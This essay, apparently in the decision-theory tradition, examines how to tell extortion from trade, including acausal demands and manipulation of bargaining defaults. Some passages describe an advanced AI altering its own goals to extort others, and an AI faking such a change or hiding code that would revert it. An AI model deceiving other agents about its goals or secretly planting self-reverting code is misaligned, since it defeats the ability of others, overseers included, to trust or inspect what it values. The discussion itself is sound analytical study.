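A target can apply the test only to demands it recognises. Christiano used the term "implicit extortion" for cases in which the attacker never states a threat but does harm whenever the target fails to do what the attacker wants. His example is the program that learns to pay $100 because every refusal brings an attack. It still refuses one request in ten because it explores, meaning it occasionally tries something other than what has worked best so far. These refusals are rare enough that the attacker is $400 ahead after ten requests.

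The attacker's profit depends on how often the program explores. If each attack costs $500, the attacker makes money as long as the program refuses fewer than one request in six. Christiano thought 10% was already a generous estimate of the exploration rate, since a system that makes important decisions can't risk trying something crazy that often.

The attack is more expensive at first, while the program still refuses most of the time. Christiano's attacker avoids this by starting with rewards. It might pay the program $20 whenever the program sends $10, then gradually reduce the reward until paying is the program's usual behavior, and finally begin to punish refusals. In both phases the program learns that paying is better than refusing, so it doesn't detect the change from trade to extortion.

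Under the policy-relative test, the second phase is extortion, but the program can apply the test only if it recognizes that its own policy causes the attacks. Christiano imagines an attacker that runs a smear campaign whenever a company changes its product. The company may well conclude that its customers dislike change. A system that plans using a model it has built of its surroundings can make the same mistake, because the model accurately predicts that anger will follow changes to the product.

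More experience won't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose the attacker would give up after twenty refusals in a row. Each refusal costs the program $150, while paying costs $100, so twenty refusals cost an extra $1,000. The program would recover that by avoiding the next ten requests. But if it changes its behaviour after a few bad results, it will return to paying long before the twentieth refusal. According to Christiano, this happens because the harm from being a payer appears over a longer period than the program takes to adjust its policy.

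Recent experiments show learners giving in to this kind of pressure. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), the researchers first trained an agent against a varied pool of simple opponents, until it could quickly work out the best response to whichever one it met. They then froze this agent and trained a new one solely against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, which was vulnerable because it responded so well to incentives and could not push back. When the researchers trained two extorting agents against each other, however, each pushed the other towards cooperation, so being open to pressure helped both.

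Outcomes alone may not show which agent is pressuring the other. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes small language models that learned to set prices against a rival playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the other side's last move. Models that took future rounds into account learned to keep their prices at the monopoly level, while models that took only the current round into account undercut the rival. The first group had learned to be deterred, although nobody had threatened them. Against a rival that cheated, a model learned to play tit-for-tat itself, and the paper notes that this can't be told apart from deterrence by looking at outcomes alone.

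The researchers therefore made an agent depart from its usual behaviour and checked whether its rival reacted. This exposed agents that punish. A target could run the same check on a suspected extortioner. The target would learn that harm follows refusal, but to apply the policy-relative test it would also need to know whether the harm would stop if it kept refusing.

### Is it rational to refuse once the demand is made?

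Even if refusing is the better policy, it might be irrational to refuse a demand that has already been made. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, an indiscretion would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but imperfect predictor. You are certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks that you should obviously pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once you have been blackmailed.

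The disagreement is partly about which agents to compare. If the first pressure demander in the table above misreads policies 10% of the time, refusers lose 1 on average across all cases and payers lose 3.6. But among targets that face the demand, refusers lose 10 and payers lose 4. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory, but he doesn't think this shows that each refusal is rational. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

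One commenter replied that Schwarz had overstated the theory's recommendation, because under the theory an agent should pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer always approaches payers, as in Fiona's case, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly approaches fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on the error rate, but pointed out that under the theory an agent should still refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough, which is all his objection needs.

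A bolder reply is that the outcome can depend on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. Someone who seems to face a demand might be only a hypothetical version of the target, the version whose behaviour the blackmailer is predicting. If this version refuses, the real target is never blackmailed. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He seems right about this in the $1 case, where the letter has arrived and the blackmailer can make mistakes.

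*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to satisfy both sides. Everyone agrees that a target should, if it can, commit to refusing before a blackmailer makes its prediction. The essay therefore treats refusal as keeping that commitment, and leaves open whether refusing is rational when the time comes. Keeping such a commitment can be disastrous. In the essay's most extreme example, a person burns to death rather than clean up some glitter, because a predictor has made an error with odds of one in a trillion trillion.

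The policy-relative test can survive Schwarz's objection, because it only has to identify which policy does better. If he is right, giving in to a demand can be rational even when the demand is extortion. But then the target could no longer use the test to decide what to do, which is what decision theorists wanted the distinction for.

Schwarz's own proposal is to make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse without any new decision theory. In the pressure case, pride would have to lower the target's value for paying by more than 6, from −4 to below −10. But a target that felt the same about the own-use demander would refuse there too, and lose 10 instead of 4. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes a similar proposal for advanced AI, which could publicly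 give itself a strong dislike of giving in to blackmail. The agent would still need to recognize blackmail, and the paper has difficulty defining it. An opponent who insists on $80 of a shared sum seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95.

Removing messages reverses which kind of agent pays. Schwarz defends causal decision theory, which recommends paying the blackmailer in his example because the demand has already been made and paying physically prevents the harm. An acausal target's payment has no physical effect on the demander, so causal decision theory recommends refusing everyone, including the own-use demander. That demander foresees the refusal and runs its process, and the target loses 10. Only an agent that reasons about its policy would have paid 4 to prevent this loss.

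## Can a demander manipulate the default?

MBlume worried that the non-responsive baseline gives demanders a reason to become sadistic, because their threats would then look like offers. A demander can also shift the default by building something, appointing a delegate or lying, and sometimes the default shifts in its favour by accident.

### Buying a taste for harm

Suppose the pressure demander can pay m to acquire the spite demander's preferences. Before the change, it loses 1 by running the process, so the target's default is 0 and a target that refuses extortion won't pay. After the change, it gains 3 by running the process, so the default falls to −10, the demand for 4 counts as trade, and the target pays. By its original values, the demander ends up with 6 − m instead of 0, so it profits from the change if m is below 6.

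The demander could also demand a larger payment. With the default at −10, any payment below 10 counts as trade. If a payment's value to the demander grows in proportion to its size, a payment of 9 is worth 13.5 to it, so the change is profitable at any m below 13.5.

The new taste has to be the right strength. If running the process were worth more than 6 to the changed demander, it would rather hurt the target than take the payment of 4. The change is also a gamble. If the target refuses anyway, the changed demander runs the process, which by its original values loses it 1 on top of m. If the target pays with probability s, the demander's expected gain is

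6s − (1 − s) − m = 7s − 1 − m.

At m = 2, the demander should make the change only if it thinks the target is more than 3/7 (about 43%) likely to pay.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI would alter its own goals in this way only if it expected the change to leave it better off by its current goals. Usually, other agents must be able to see at least part of the change, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat the AI differently. The paper quotes an earlier suggestion by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that an AI might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm it, and show this desire to an opponent. Omohundro was thinking of an AI that wants to deter attacks, but an extortioner could use the same method.

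Miller and colleagues point out that the AI would do even better if it could convince others that it had changed without really changing. It might even change its goals and hide a virus near its code to change them back later. Other agents would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. A distant target can't inspect the demander, so for acausal demands the change must show up in the target's model of the demander, and that model must also predict whether the change will last.

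When some demanders change themselves, the others can benefit. Suppose a target that uses the prior-based baseline can't tell demanders apart, and 20 in every 100 would run the process whether or not a deal was possible. The target expects to lose 2, so it classes a demand for 4 as extortion. If 21 of the other 80 acquire a taste for harm, the target expects to lose 4.1 and classes the same demand as trade. The remaining 59 pressure demanders can then collect payments without changing themselves. Each demander would prefer that somebody else spend m on changing, which may give the target some protection.

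### Finding a use for the process

If the default is what would happen without the target, a demander can't turn extortion into trade by making itself spiteful. Even a spiteful demander would have nobody to upset in that default, so its demand is still extortion.

The demander can get round this by finding a real use for the process. The man who plays loud music only so that his neighbour will pay him to stop could rent his house to a band that needs somewhere to practise. The noise would then continue even if the house next door were empty.

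Suppose the pressure demander can spend k on a factory that makes the process worth 3, which turns it into an own-use demander. If nobody pays it to stop, the factory brings in 3 − k. If the target pays 4 to have the process shut down, the demander gets 6 − k. There are two cases in which it would build:

- If k is below 3, the factory is worth building even if the target never pays. The demander has simply found a good business that happens to hurt the target.
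- If k is between 3 and 6, the factory would lose money without the target's payment. The demander builds it only to be able to offer to close it.

Once the factory is running, both demanders would run the process even if the target vanished, so in both cases the default is −10 and the demand counts as trade. The missing-target baseline can separate the cases only if one removes the target before the demander decides to build.

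### Delegates and machines

A demander can give control of the process to an agent that already has the right preferences, instead of changing its own. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, analysed such delegation in a model where two nations each divide their resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. In each nation, a leading citizen picks someone to negotiate how much each side will contribute to the public good.

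The result depends on who decides what happens if the talks fail. If the leading citizens keep that decision, both do better than they would without negotiating. If they hand it to their negotiators, each citizen gains by choosing a negotiator who cares less about the public good than the citizen does. That negotiator would contribute less if the talks failed, so the other side has more to lose from failure. Segendorff calls this kind of appointment a threat. When both sides appoint such negotiators, both end up worse off than if they had kept the decision, and possibly worse off than if they had never negotiated.

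A pressure demander could likewise create a delegate that earns 3 from the process. If the demander keeps the switch, the delegate's preferences don't affect the default, because the demander would still leave the process off when nobody pays. If the demander gives the delegate the switch, the process runs unless the target pays. The default is then −10 if the target treats the delegate as the demander, and 0 if it treats the delegate's maker as the demander.

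Shops sometimes use a mild form of this tactic by sending complaints to a clerk who has no authority to grant refunds. The clerk really can't give an angry customer a refund, but only because someone decided to withhold that authority.

A demander can use a machine instead of a delegate. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, the pressure demander could attach the process to a switch that it can't override and that leaves the process off only if the target pays. The demander still loses 1 if the process runs, but it can no longer back down. Its only possible response to a target that never pays is to run the process, so the default under the non-responsive baseline is −10.

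The table shows how the tests classify a demand for 4 if we take the demander as it is after each change. The delegate here has its own use for the process, and the target treats the delegate as the demander.

| What the pressure demander does first | Own-cost test | Non-responsive baseline | Missing-target baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| Learns to enjoy the target's distress | Trade | Trade | Extortion |
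| Builds a factory that uses the process | Trade | Trade | Trade |
| Gives the process to a delegate | Trade | Trade | Trade |
| Gives up its ability to back down | Extortion | Trade | Trade |

In the last row, the own-cost test, which checks whether carrying out the threat hurts the demander, does better than the more careful baselines. This is because it classifies the demand by what the demander would prefer, and committing in advance doesn't change the demander's preferences.

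### Photographers who never planned it

The default can also shift without anyone trying to shift it. In one of Armstrong's examples, a couple having an affair happens to be in the background of a picture of something else, and the photographer charges them a reasonable fee for not using it. In another, no photographer deliberately works where such couples meet, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit and change jobs, so the only ones left are those near the couples, who can sell them their pictures.

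Suppose a photographer needs $100 a day to stay in business, and ordinary pictures bring in $90 a day anywhere in the city. Photographers near certain hotels earn another $30 a day on average from couples who pay to suppress pictures of themselves. These photographers survive on $120, while those in the rest of the city give up. None of the survivors chose the area for its couples, and each would have taken the same pictures even if a particular couple were known never to pay. The fee is therefore a trade if we judge each couple separately. But if no couple ever paid, the photographers near the hotels would also earn only $90 and give up, leaving no pictures to suppress, so the fee is extortion if we judge all the couples together.

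The same thing could happen to distant agents. Some might enjoy harming others for no strategic reason. If targets give them resources to stop, they will be better able to survive and spread than agents without this taste. Miller and colleagues suggest that under intense competition, advanced AIs might converge on nearly the same goals, those best suited to influencing other AIs. They mean AIs that change their own goals, but competition could also favour AIs that happened to start with those goals. Such a demander would never have decided to become threatening, so a target looking for that decision would not find one.

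### Stones and boulders

If demanders can turn themselves into things that don't respond to what targets do, targets might do best to treat them like agents that do respond. One proposal uses the example of a stone with "Threat" written on it, which stands for a player whose behaviour is fixed in a game with known payoffs. It says the target should treat the stone exactly as it would treat an agent making the same threat, even though nothing the target does will change the stone's behaviour. A target that makes exceptions for stones gives demanders a reason to use them.

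A driver should swerve for a boulder rolling towards her car, and for an animal too simple to predict what she will do. But if she swerves for anything that can't respond to her, a demander has a reason to appear unable to respond, or to send something that can't.

Defenders of the proposal reply that whether the driver should swerve depends on why the boulder is there. She should swerve if it came loose in the rain, because her policy has no effect on how many boulders fall, but not if somebody pushed it because drivers swerve. Similarly, they say a tenant should pay if the landlord would otherwise evict him to let the flat to someone else, but he no longer has this reason to pay if the eviction is useful only for frightening him into paying.

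The reply is sound, but it removes the proposal's main attraction, which was that the target could respond to a threat without examining what makes it. The target now has to know where the stone came from. It also has to accept that some stones will hit it, because not every thrower predicts well.

*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, an online question about threats, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an originator of functional decision theory, who uses a different rock as a standard. He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock would, since behaving like a rock is easy. He makes an exception for opponents that will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. In his view, an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats.

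A rock never pays. A pressure demander that foresees this gains nothing by acquiring spite or building a switch it can't override, so the rock ends up with 0. A target that pays because the demander changed itself ends up with −4 and fails Yudkowsky's standard. Against a demander that had a use for the process all along, the rock gets −10, which is worse than paying 4. To do well in both cases, the target has to work out whether the demander became dangerous because it expected payment.

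### Going back to before the change

MBlume raised the problem of manipulation and also suggested the main reply to it. A demander would not have made itself sadistic if it did not expect its target to respond to incentives. The target can therefore apply the non-responsive baseline to the demander's earlier decision about whether to become sadistic.

Suppose the pressure demander that can buy spite expects the target never to pay. It would lose m by changing and, by its original values, another 1 by running the process afterwards. It loses nothing if it doesn't change, so it doesn't, the process stays off, the default is 0, and the demand is extortion. By the same reasoning, the demands in the delegate and switch cases are also extortion. The factory counts as a trader's if k is below 3 and as an extortioner's if k is between 3 and 6, and both results seem right.

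The target must be careful about what it takes from the earlier time. Suppose the demander became spiteful during a war with a third party and would have done so even if the target had never been worth threatening. If the target calculates what the demander would do with its old preferences, it gets a default of 0 and refuses. But the demander did not change in order to be paid, so refusing deters nothing and the target loses 10. If the target instead calculates what the earlier demander would have become without hope of payment, it gets a default of −10 and pays. The second method better fits the purpose of the non-responsive baseline because it separates harms that a policy of refusal could have prevented from those it could not.

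Even with the right method, refusing can leave the target worse off. A demander that has really changed will run the process if refused, leaving the target with −10 instead of −4. The target accepts this risk because a demander that foresees refusal has no reason to change. Refusing works less well the more demanders change anyway. Suppose every demander that could change does so if the target pays, while only a fraction g do so if it refuses, perhaps because they misjudge the target. Refusing is then better if g is below 0.4, the same threshold as for a mixture of own-use and pressure demanders.

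The target also has to know the demander's history. Two demanders could now be identical programs even though one has always been spiteful and the other became spiteful to collect payments. The target should pay the first and refuse the second, but it can't tell them apart by modelling what they are now. It has to model how each came to be spiteful, and a demander that changed itself for profit has an incentive to erase the evidence. The target must also decide how far back to look, and there may be no natural place to stop.

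### Lying about preferences

A demander may need far fewer resources to lie about its preferences than to change them. If the pressure demander convinces the target that it earns 3 from the process, the default moves from 0 to −10, just as it would after a real change, but the demander saves m.

Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, showed that lying still works when an outside authority fixes the default so that neither party's reports can change it. His result covers several rules that choose an agreement from the parties' reported utilities, including the Nash bargaining solution. Under the Nash rule, a party who knows everyone's preferences can force the choice of any outcome that involves no lottery and leaves both parties better off than the default, provided the other party reports honestly.

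To prove this, let O be the outcome the liar wants. The liar reports that every other admissible pure outcome would leave it worse off than the default. This makes those outcomes inadmissible, so O is the only admissible pure outcome left.

The Nash solution can also choose a lottery between outcomes, and Armstrong notes that the liar may then have to exaggerate more. One can work out how much. Suppose the demander is the liar. Let T(x) be the target's gain over the default from outcome x, let D(O) be the demander's true gain from O, and let D′(x) be the gain it reports for x. It reports D(O) truthfully, and for every other pure outcome it reports a gain low enough that

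T(x)/T(O) + D′(x)/D(O) ≤ 2.

A lottery's sum is an average of these sums, so it is also at most 2. The product of two non-negative numbers is at most the square of their average, which here is at most 1. So no lottery that leaves both parties at or above the default has a larger product of gains than O.

In the own-use case, for example, the process runs by default, which leaves the parties at (−10, 3). An outside authority has fixed this as the disagreement point. The target can pay 3, 6 or 9 to have the process shut down, and each unit it pays is worth 1.5 to the demander.

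| Payment | Target's gain | Demander's true gain | Product of true gains | Gain the demander reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.5 | 10.5 | −52.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 | −21 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

If both parties are honest, the Nash solution is a payment of 6. If the demander instead reports the gains in the last column, only a payment of 9 appears to benefit both, and the target agrees to it. The target is still 1 better off than under the default and may think it has done well. An externally fixed default keeps the target from falling below −10 but doesn't protect its gains above that level.

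The target can lie in the same way to get a payment of 3. If both agents lie, no payment appears to benefit them both, so they are left with the default. The process runs and they get (−10, 3), although a payment of 6 would have given them (−6, 9).

In a follow-up, *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extends the result to every bargaining rule that depends only on the disagreement point and the parties' utilities. Under such a rule, a liar can claim to be any possible partner and get the outcome that partner could have got by reporting honestly. Lying gains nothing if the rule picks one party at random and lets it decide everything, because that party already gets its favourite outcome by telling the truth. But this rule wastes most of the gains from trade, and Armstrong suspects that only variants of it remove the incentive to lie, though other rules may weaken that incentive.

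The result is less alarming when there are limits on what the parties can claim. Segendorff describes a 1979 paper in which Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian found that when people bargain under the Nash solution and can misreport their preferences, each party's best strategy is to claim to be indifferent to risk. This is a much smaller lie than reporting that a payment worth 9 would be a disaster.

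Two agents that only predict each other don't make reports, so lying means influencing what the other agent's model predicts. For example, a demander could be a program that looks spiteful when simulated but would not actually run the process. Whether this takes fewer resources than real spite depends on how closely the target examines the program. A model accurate enough for the target to rely on may also be accurate enough to expose the lie.

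### When an earlier choice changes the default

An honest agent that doesn't want to threaten anyone can also have reason to care how its actions affect a later default. Armstrong noticed this in his own bargaining rule, the mutual worth bargaining solution. The rule rescales each party's utility so that the default is worth 0 and the party's best possible outcome is worth 1, then picks the outcome with the highest total rescaled utility.

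Suppose Alice owns 11 units of a resource, Carol owns 10, and each wants as much as possible. Alice could gain at most 10 units and Carol at most 11, so after rescaling, each unit is worth 1/10 to Alice and 1/11 to Carol. The total is highest if Alice gets everything. Now suppose that before they bargain, somebody offers 5 units to Alice and 7 to Carol, and Alice can accept or refuse for both of them. If she accepts, she will own 16 units and Carol 17, and Carol will get all 33 under the rule. Alice therefore refuses the gift, even though it would have made both of them richer.

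This example depends on an unusual rule. Under the Nash solution, Alice and Carol would each keep what they owned, and Alice would accept the gift. But the Nash solution can create the same kind of incentive. Suppose two people are dividing 10 units and would get 2 each if they failed to agree. They split the remaining 6 equally, so each gets 5. If one of them could raise these fallbacks to 3 for herself and 6 for the other, only 1 unit would be left to split and she would get 3.5, so she would rather leave both fallbacks at 2.

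Armstrong's remedy for Alice and Carol is to fix the default before the gift is on offer. He also saw a difficulty with this remedy, because Alice chooses whether to accept the gift, and Carol would like to bargain over that choice.

### Targets can do it too

A target can make itself less vulnerable before a demander considers it. In the own-use case, the demander can charge almost 10 because the process would do the target 10 worth of harm. If the target builds a shelter that reduces the harm to 3, the default rises from −10 to −3, so the demander can charge at most 3 and a demand for 4 would be extortion. If the demander would otherwise have charged 9, the shelter is worth building for any cost below 6, even though the target still pays the demander and never uses the shelter.

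The target can also change what it minds. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who acquires a strong aversion to platinum spheres with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Bob now threatens to make such a sphere instead of threatening something she originally cared about, so carrying out his threat does no damage by her original values. The essay warns that Bob can still extort resources, because Alice should ideally respond to his new threats as she did to the old ones. A surrogate goal also doesn't protect the target from an own-use demander, whose process still destroys whatever it destroyed before.

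A more aggressive target could commit itself to retaliating if the process runs. Suppose it can do something in its own region that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the own-use demander's by 4. This commitment is close to the desire for revenge that Omohundro described. Running the process is now worth 3 − 4 = −1 to the demander, the same as in the pressure case, so the demander leaves it off and the target gets 0 without giving the demander anything.

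From the demander's side, however, the target is demanding that it give up the process for nothing, and threatening retaliation that would leave the target itself worse off. If the target believed that the demander would never respond to incentives, it would not spend 1 on retaliation, and the demander would keep its 3, whereas giving in leaves the demander with 0. By the non-responsive baseline, the demander's original offer to stop for a payment was trade, and the target's threat is extortion.

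## Are these definitions circular?

Suppose a programmer tells an artificial agent to refuse extortion, and defines extortion as any demand that the agent is better off being known to refuse. This tells the agent only to refuse the demands it is better off being known to refuse, which doesn't help it work out which demands those are.

Nesov made the complaint of circularity in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. Will Sawin had suggested that refusing blackmail is meant to encourage people to bargain instead of blackmailing. Nesov replied that this either left "blackmail" undefined or made it "a trivial restating of the decision, not a property of the decision problem". This fits his hypothesis that the feeling of being blackmailed is a decision not to cooperate that the mind has already made.

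### A label that repeats the decision

Nesov's complaint applies to the policy-relative test, which defines extortion by what the target is better off refusing. But the test still requires a calculation, and the result depends on the demander. A target can compare the policies "always pay 4" and "never pay" without mentioning extortion, and find that paying is better against the own-use demander and refusing is better against the pressure demander. The test is like the advice "buy underpriced shares", which tells an investor very little until they work out what a share is worth.

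There is a real circle if one of the policies is "refuse extortion and accept everything else". The target can't calculate how well this policy does until it knows which demands the policy refuses. It can escape by trying each way of labelling the demands. Suppose it is equally likely to face an own-use or a pressure demander, and both predict it perfectly:

| Demanders labelled extortioners, and so refused | Target's average payoff |
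|---|---|
| Neither | −4 |
| Both | −5 |
| Own-use only | −7 |
| Pressure only | −2 |

The last labelling is the best, so the target adopts it. It never needed to know in advance what extortion was.

The label also differs from the decision the target would make on the spot. Once the target faces the pressure demander's threat, it loses 4 by paying and 10 by refusing, so it would pay if it compared only those options. The label is based on an earlier comparison, made when refusing could still prevent the demand. One commenter imagined a society that refuses extortioners because it understands game theory, and an outsider who copies the refusals without learning the reasons. The outsider gets most of the benefit with much less thought. People's sense of blackmail could work the same way. Nesov would then be right about where the label comes from, but the label would still be informative.

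In at least one case, people's feelings match a definition that nobody designed to fit that case. A participant in the thread mentioned that nineteenth-century railways put deliberately uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would buy second-class tickets, and that many people find this revolting. A railway would have no reason to install bad benches if they were no cheaper than good ones and it thought no passenger would ever move up a class. By the non-responsive baseline, passengers who pay to escape the benches are therefore victims of a mild extortion. This suggests that the feeling responds to something in the situation. But it may be a poor guide for distant agents. Another participant suspected that it evolved among people who could easily tell being stabbed from being given fish, and who had a strong sense of what would happen without any negotiation.

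A similar charge applies to the non-responsive baseline. One commenter took the default to be what the blackmailer would do if it knew the target would not respond, and said this made "don't respond to blackmail" "rather tautologically true". It is a tautology if the demander predicts perfectly, because a known refuser then gets exactly the default payoff. But suppose the pressure demander misreads its target 40% of the time and can see whether it has been paid. The target then loses 4 on average if it refuses and 2.4 if it pays. The demand is still extortion by the baseline, yet the target does better to pay, so "refuse extortion" is not a tautology under this definition.

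### Two patterns that sustain themselves

A harder problem is that the demander's character can depend on how it expects targets to respond, while the right response depends on the demander's character. Take the pressure demander that can acquire a taste for the target's distress, and suppose the change costs it 2. The target refuses demanders that would lose by running the process, and has to choose a policy for those that would gain. With the target's payoff first, and the demander's measured by its original values, the outcomes are:

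| | Demander stays as it is | Demander acquires the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays demanders that gain from the process | (0, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| Target refuses them | (0, 0) | (−10, −3) |

If targets pay changed demanders, the demander gets 4 by changing and 0 by staying as it is, so it changes. Once it has changed, the target loses 4 by paying and 10 by refusing, so it pays. If targets refuse changed demanders, the demander would lose 3 by changing, so it doesn't, and the target loses nothing by having a policy of refusing. In both patterns, each side does as well as it can given what the other does.

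The definitions don't determine which of these patterns occurs. If the target applies the non-responsive baseline to the demander after it has changed, the demand counts as trade. A target that accepts trade will then pay, which is why the demander changed. If the target instead applies the baseline to the demander's earlier decision to change, the demand counts as extortion, but a demander that expects targets to pay anyway won't be deterred.

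The order of moves decides between them. If the demander changes first and the target then responds, they end at (−4, 4). If the target fixes its policy first and the demander then responds, they end at (0, 0). If both act as though they had moved first, the demander changes, the target refuses, and they end at (−10, −3), the worst outcome for both.

MBlume suggested looking back to the demander's decision to become sadistic, and ended with "etc. etc." This does lead to a regress. The demander can foresee that the target will look back one step, and can act a step earlier. For example, it could become the sort of agent that acquires harmful tastes whether or not anybody will pay. The target can look back to that decision too, and so on.

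Another participant described a simpler way for a demander to get ahead, which is to adopt a rule of threatening everyone, whether or not a particular target will pay. Refusing then no longer prevents threats, so each target does better by paying. If a pressure demander gains 6 from each target that pays and loses 1 on each that refuses, it comes out ahead as long as more than one target in seven pays. But if all targets refuse whatever rule it adopts, the demander only loses. A rule therefore leads to the same two patterns as a taste.

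The regress about the demander's tastes often ends if the target looks back far enough. Suppose the demander is a civilisation whose values evolved before any of its members had thought about distant agents. Those values can't have been chosen to extract payments, so the target can start from them and ask which later changes the civilisation would have made without hope of payment. If the demander is a machine whose designers already had distant targets in mind, the target can start from the designers' values instead. Looking back this way settles how to label the demand.

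Both agents' policies have histories, so it isn't settled which came first. The target may have decided to refuse because it predicted demanders that change themselves, and the demander may have decided to change because it predicted targets that give in. Each can respond to the other's policy before the other has adopted it. One commenter compared this kind of strategy to that of poison arrow frogs, whose poison benefits them only by harming animals that eat them. A predator that meets a frog can't affect whether the frog is poisonous, so the frog has moved first. Nothing similar determines which of two distant predictors moves first. Someone has to stipulate the order, and a rule that always gives the first move to the target is as much an assumption as one that gives it to the demander. Another commenter called blackmailing someone and committing in advance to avoid blackmail "very similar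 processes".

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. It proves that such agents need not get stuck in an endless loop of "I predict that you predict that I predict". Their beliefs about each other can fit together, but there may be several ways to fit them together, so much can depend on a starting assumption.

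In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma over and over and see each other's moves. Each starts with a probability α that the other is identical to itself. Let m be the probability that an agent drawn at random from the alternatives would keep defecting for ever against a defector. If

α > m / (1 + m),

the agents defect for a while, until their matching moves convince them that they are alike, and then cooperate for ever. Otherwise, they defect for ever. With m at 0.25, the threshold is 0.2, so agents that start at 21% end up cooperating and agents that start at 19% never do. In both cases their predictions of what actually happens become accurate. Distant agents are worse placed, since they don't even have a record of each other's moves to learn from.

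Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent can be trapped by beliefs it never tests. For any fixed behavior, some beliefs make that behavior optimal, such as the belief that any departure from it would be disastrous. A target that always pays because it is sure it would lose 10 by refusing never finds out whether it was right.

### The moon made of cheese

Every default describes something other than what happens, and some of these descriptions may be logically impossible. ShardPhoenix suggested that the default is what would happen if the other person never communicated with the target. Nesov replied that the other person did communicate, through a more or less deterministic process. He asked why falsely assuming that they didn't communicate doesn't imply that the moon is made of cheese.

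In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If a program's code guarantees that it makes a demand, the statement "it makes no demand" contradicts the code. Together, the code and the statement imply every claim about the target's default payoff, including that it is 0 and that it is −10.

ShardPhoenix answered that people reason about what didn't happen all the time without reaching such conclusions. Nesov agreed and asked how they do it. Kingreaper proposed that they imagine the smallest change that would make the supposition true. If we simulate the universe as it was just before the blackmailer made contact, and slightly change the blackmailer's brain so that he decides against it, the simulated moon will still be made of rock. Kingreaper also distinguished two kinds of "if". "If I did not post this comment, you are a pizza" is true in classical logic because he did post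 it, but "If I had not posted this comment, you would be a pizza" is false.

Nesov asked why a merely similar world should matter to someone who cares about the real one, and exactly what one should alter to construct it. He asked whether one should also alter other people's thoughts about the person whose decision is changed. Kingreaper replied that one should, to the extent that the person's properties at the time caused those thoughts. Nesov found such answers too informal, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

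Kingreaper's answer is good enough for an ordinary blackmailer, but for an acausal demand the result depends on Nesov's question about other people's thoughts. Suppose we tap the pressure demander's brain so that it makes no demand and leaves the process off. The demander has no causal influence on the target, so by Kingreaper's rule the target's thoughts stay as they were. The target still predicts the demand by working through the demander's program, which the tap hasn't altered, and a target disposed to pay still pays 4. Its default payoff is then −4, the same as its payoff from complying, so the clearest case of extortion counts as neither extortion nor trade under these definitions. To imagine a world without the demand, we have to suppose that the program itself has a different output, both in the demander and in the target's calculation, even though a program's output for a given input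 is a mathematical fact.

The baselines don't all run into this problem in the same way. If the target knows the demander's program, they require the following:

| Default | What the target has to suppose or estimate | Is it logically possible? |
|---|---|---|
| The demander makes no demand | The same program, given the same input, has a different output | No |
| Non-responsive baseline | The program receives a model of a target that never responds | Yes, if the program takes such a model as an input |
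| Absence baseline | The demander's machine does not exist | Yes, but removing the program as a mathematical object is not |
| Prior-based baseline | The chance of each output, before the target has worked the output out | The target supposes nothing false, but gives some chance to outputs that are impossible |
| Policy-relative test | The target's own program refuses, and then that it pays | Only one of the two is |

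The last row shows that dropping the default doesn't avoid the difficulty, because functional decision theory also relies on impossible suppositions. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an agent following this theory picks the output that would work out best if every copy of its algorithm returned it. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain that the copies must agree for logical reasons, not causal ones. A deterministic target that will in fact pay must therefore consider what would happen if its function returned "refuse", which that function doesn't do. If this is an objection to defaults, it is also an objection to the theory that recommends refusing.

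### What the best accounts settle

Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from something impossible a counterpossible. On the traditional view, all counterpossibles are true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives two examples about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false, even though the traditional view counts it as true.

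Huang and Wen construct a logic that can separate them. Its models contain ordinary worlds, which obey classical logic, and anti-logical worlds, which need not. An impossible supposition can lead to a world where the contradiction holds but the moon is still made of rock, so it doesn't follow that the moon is made of cheese. The logic is consistent and a computer can check its theorems, which answers Nesov's question about how such reasoning is possible. But whoever builds a model can freely choose what is true in its anti-logical worlds, so two models can both obey the logic while one sets the target's default payoff at 0 and the other at −10.

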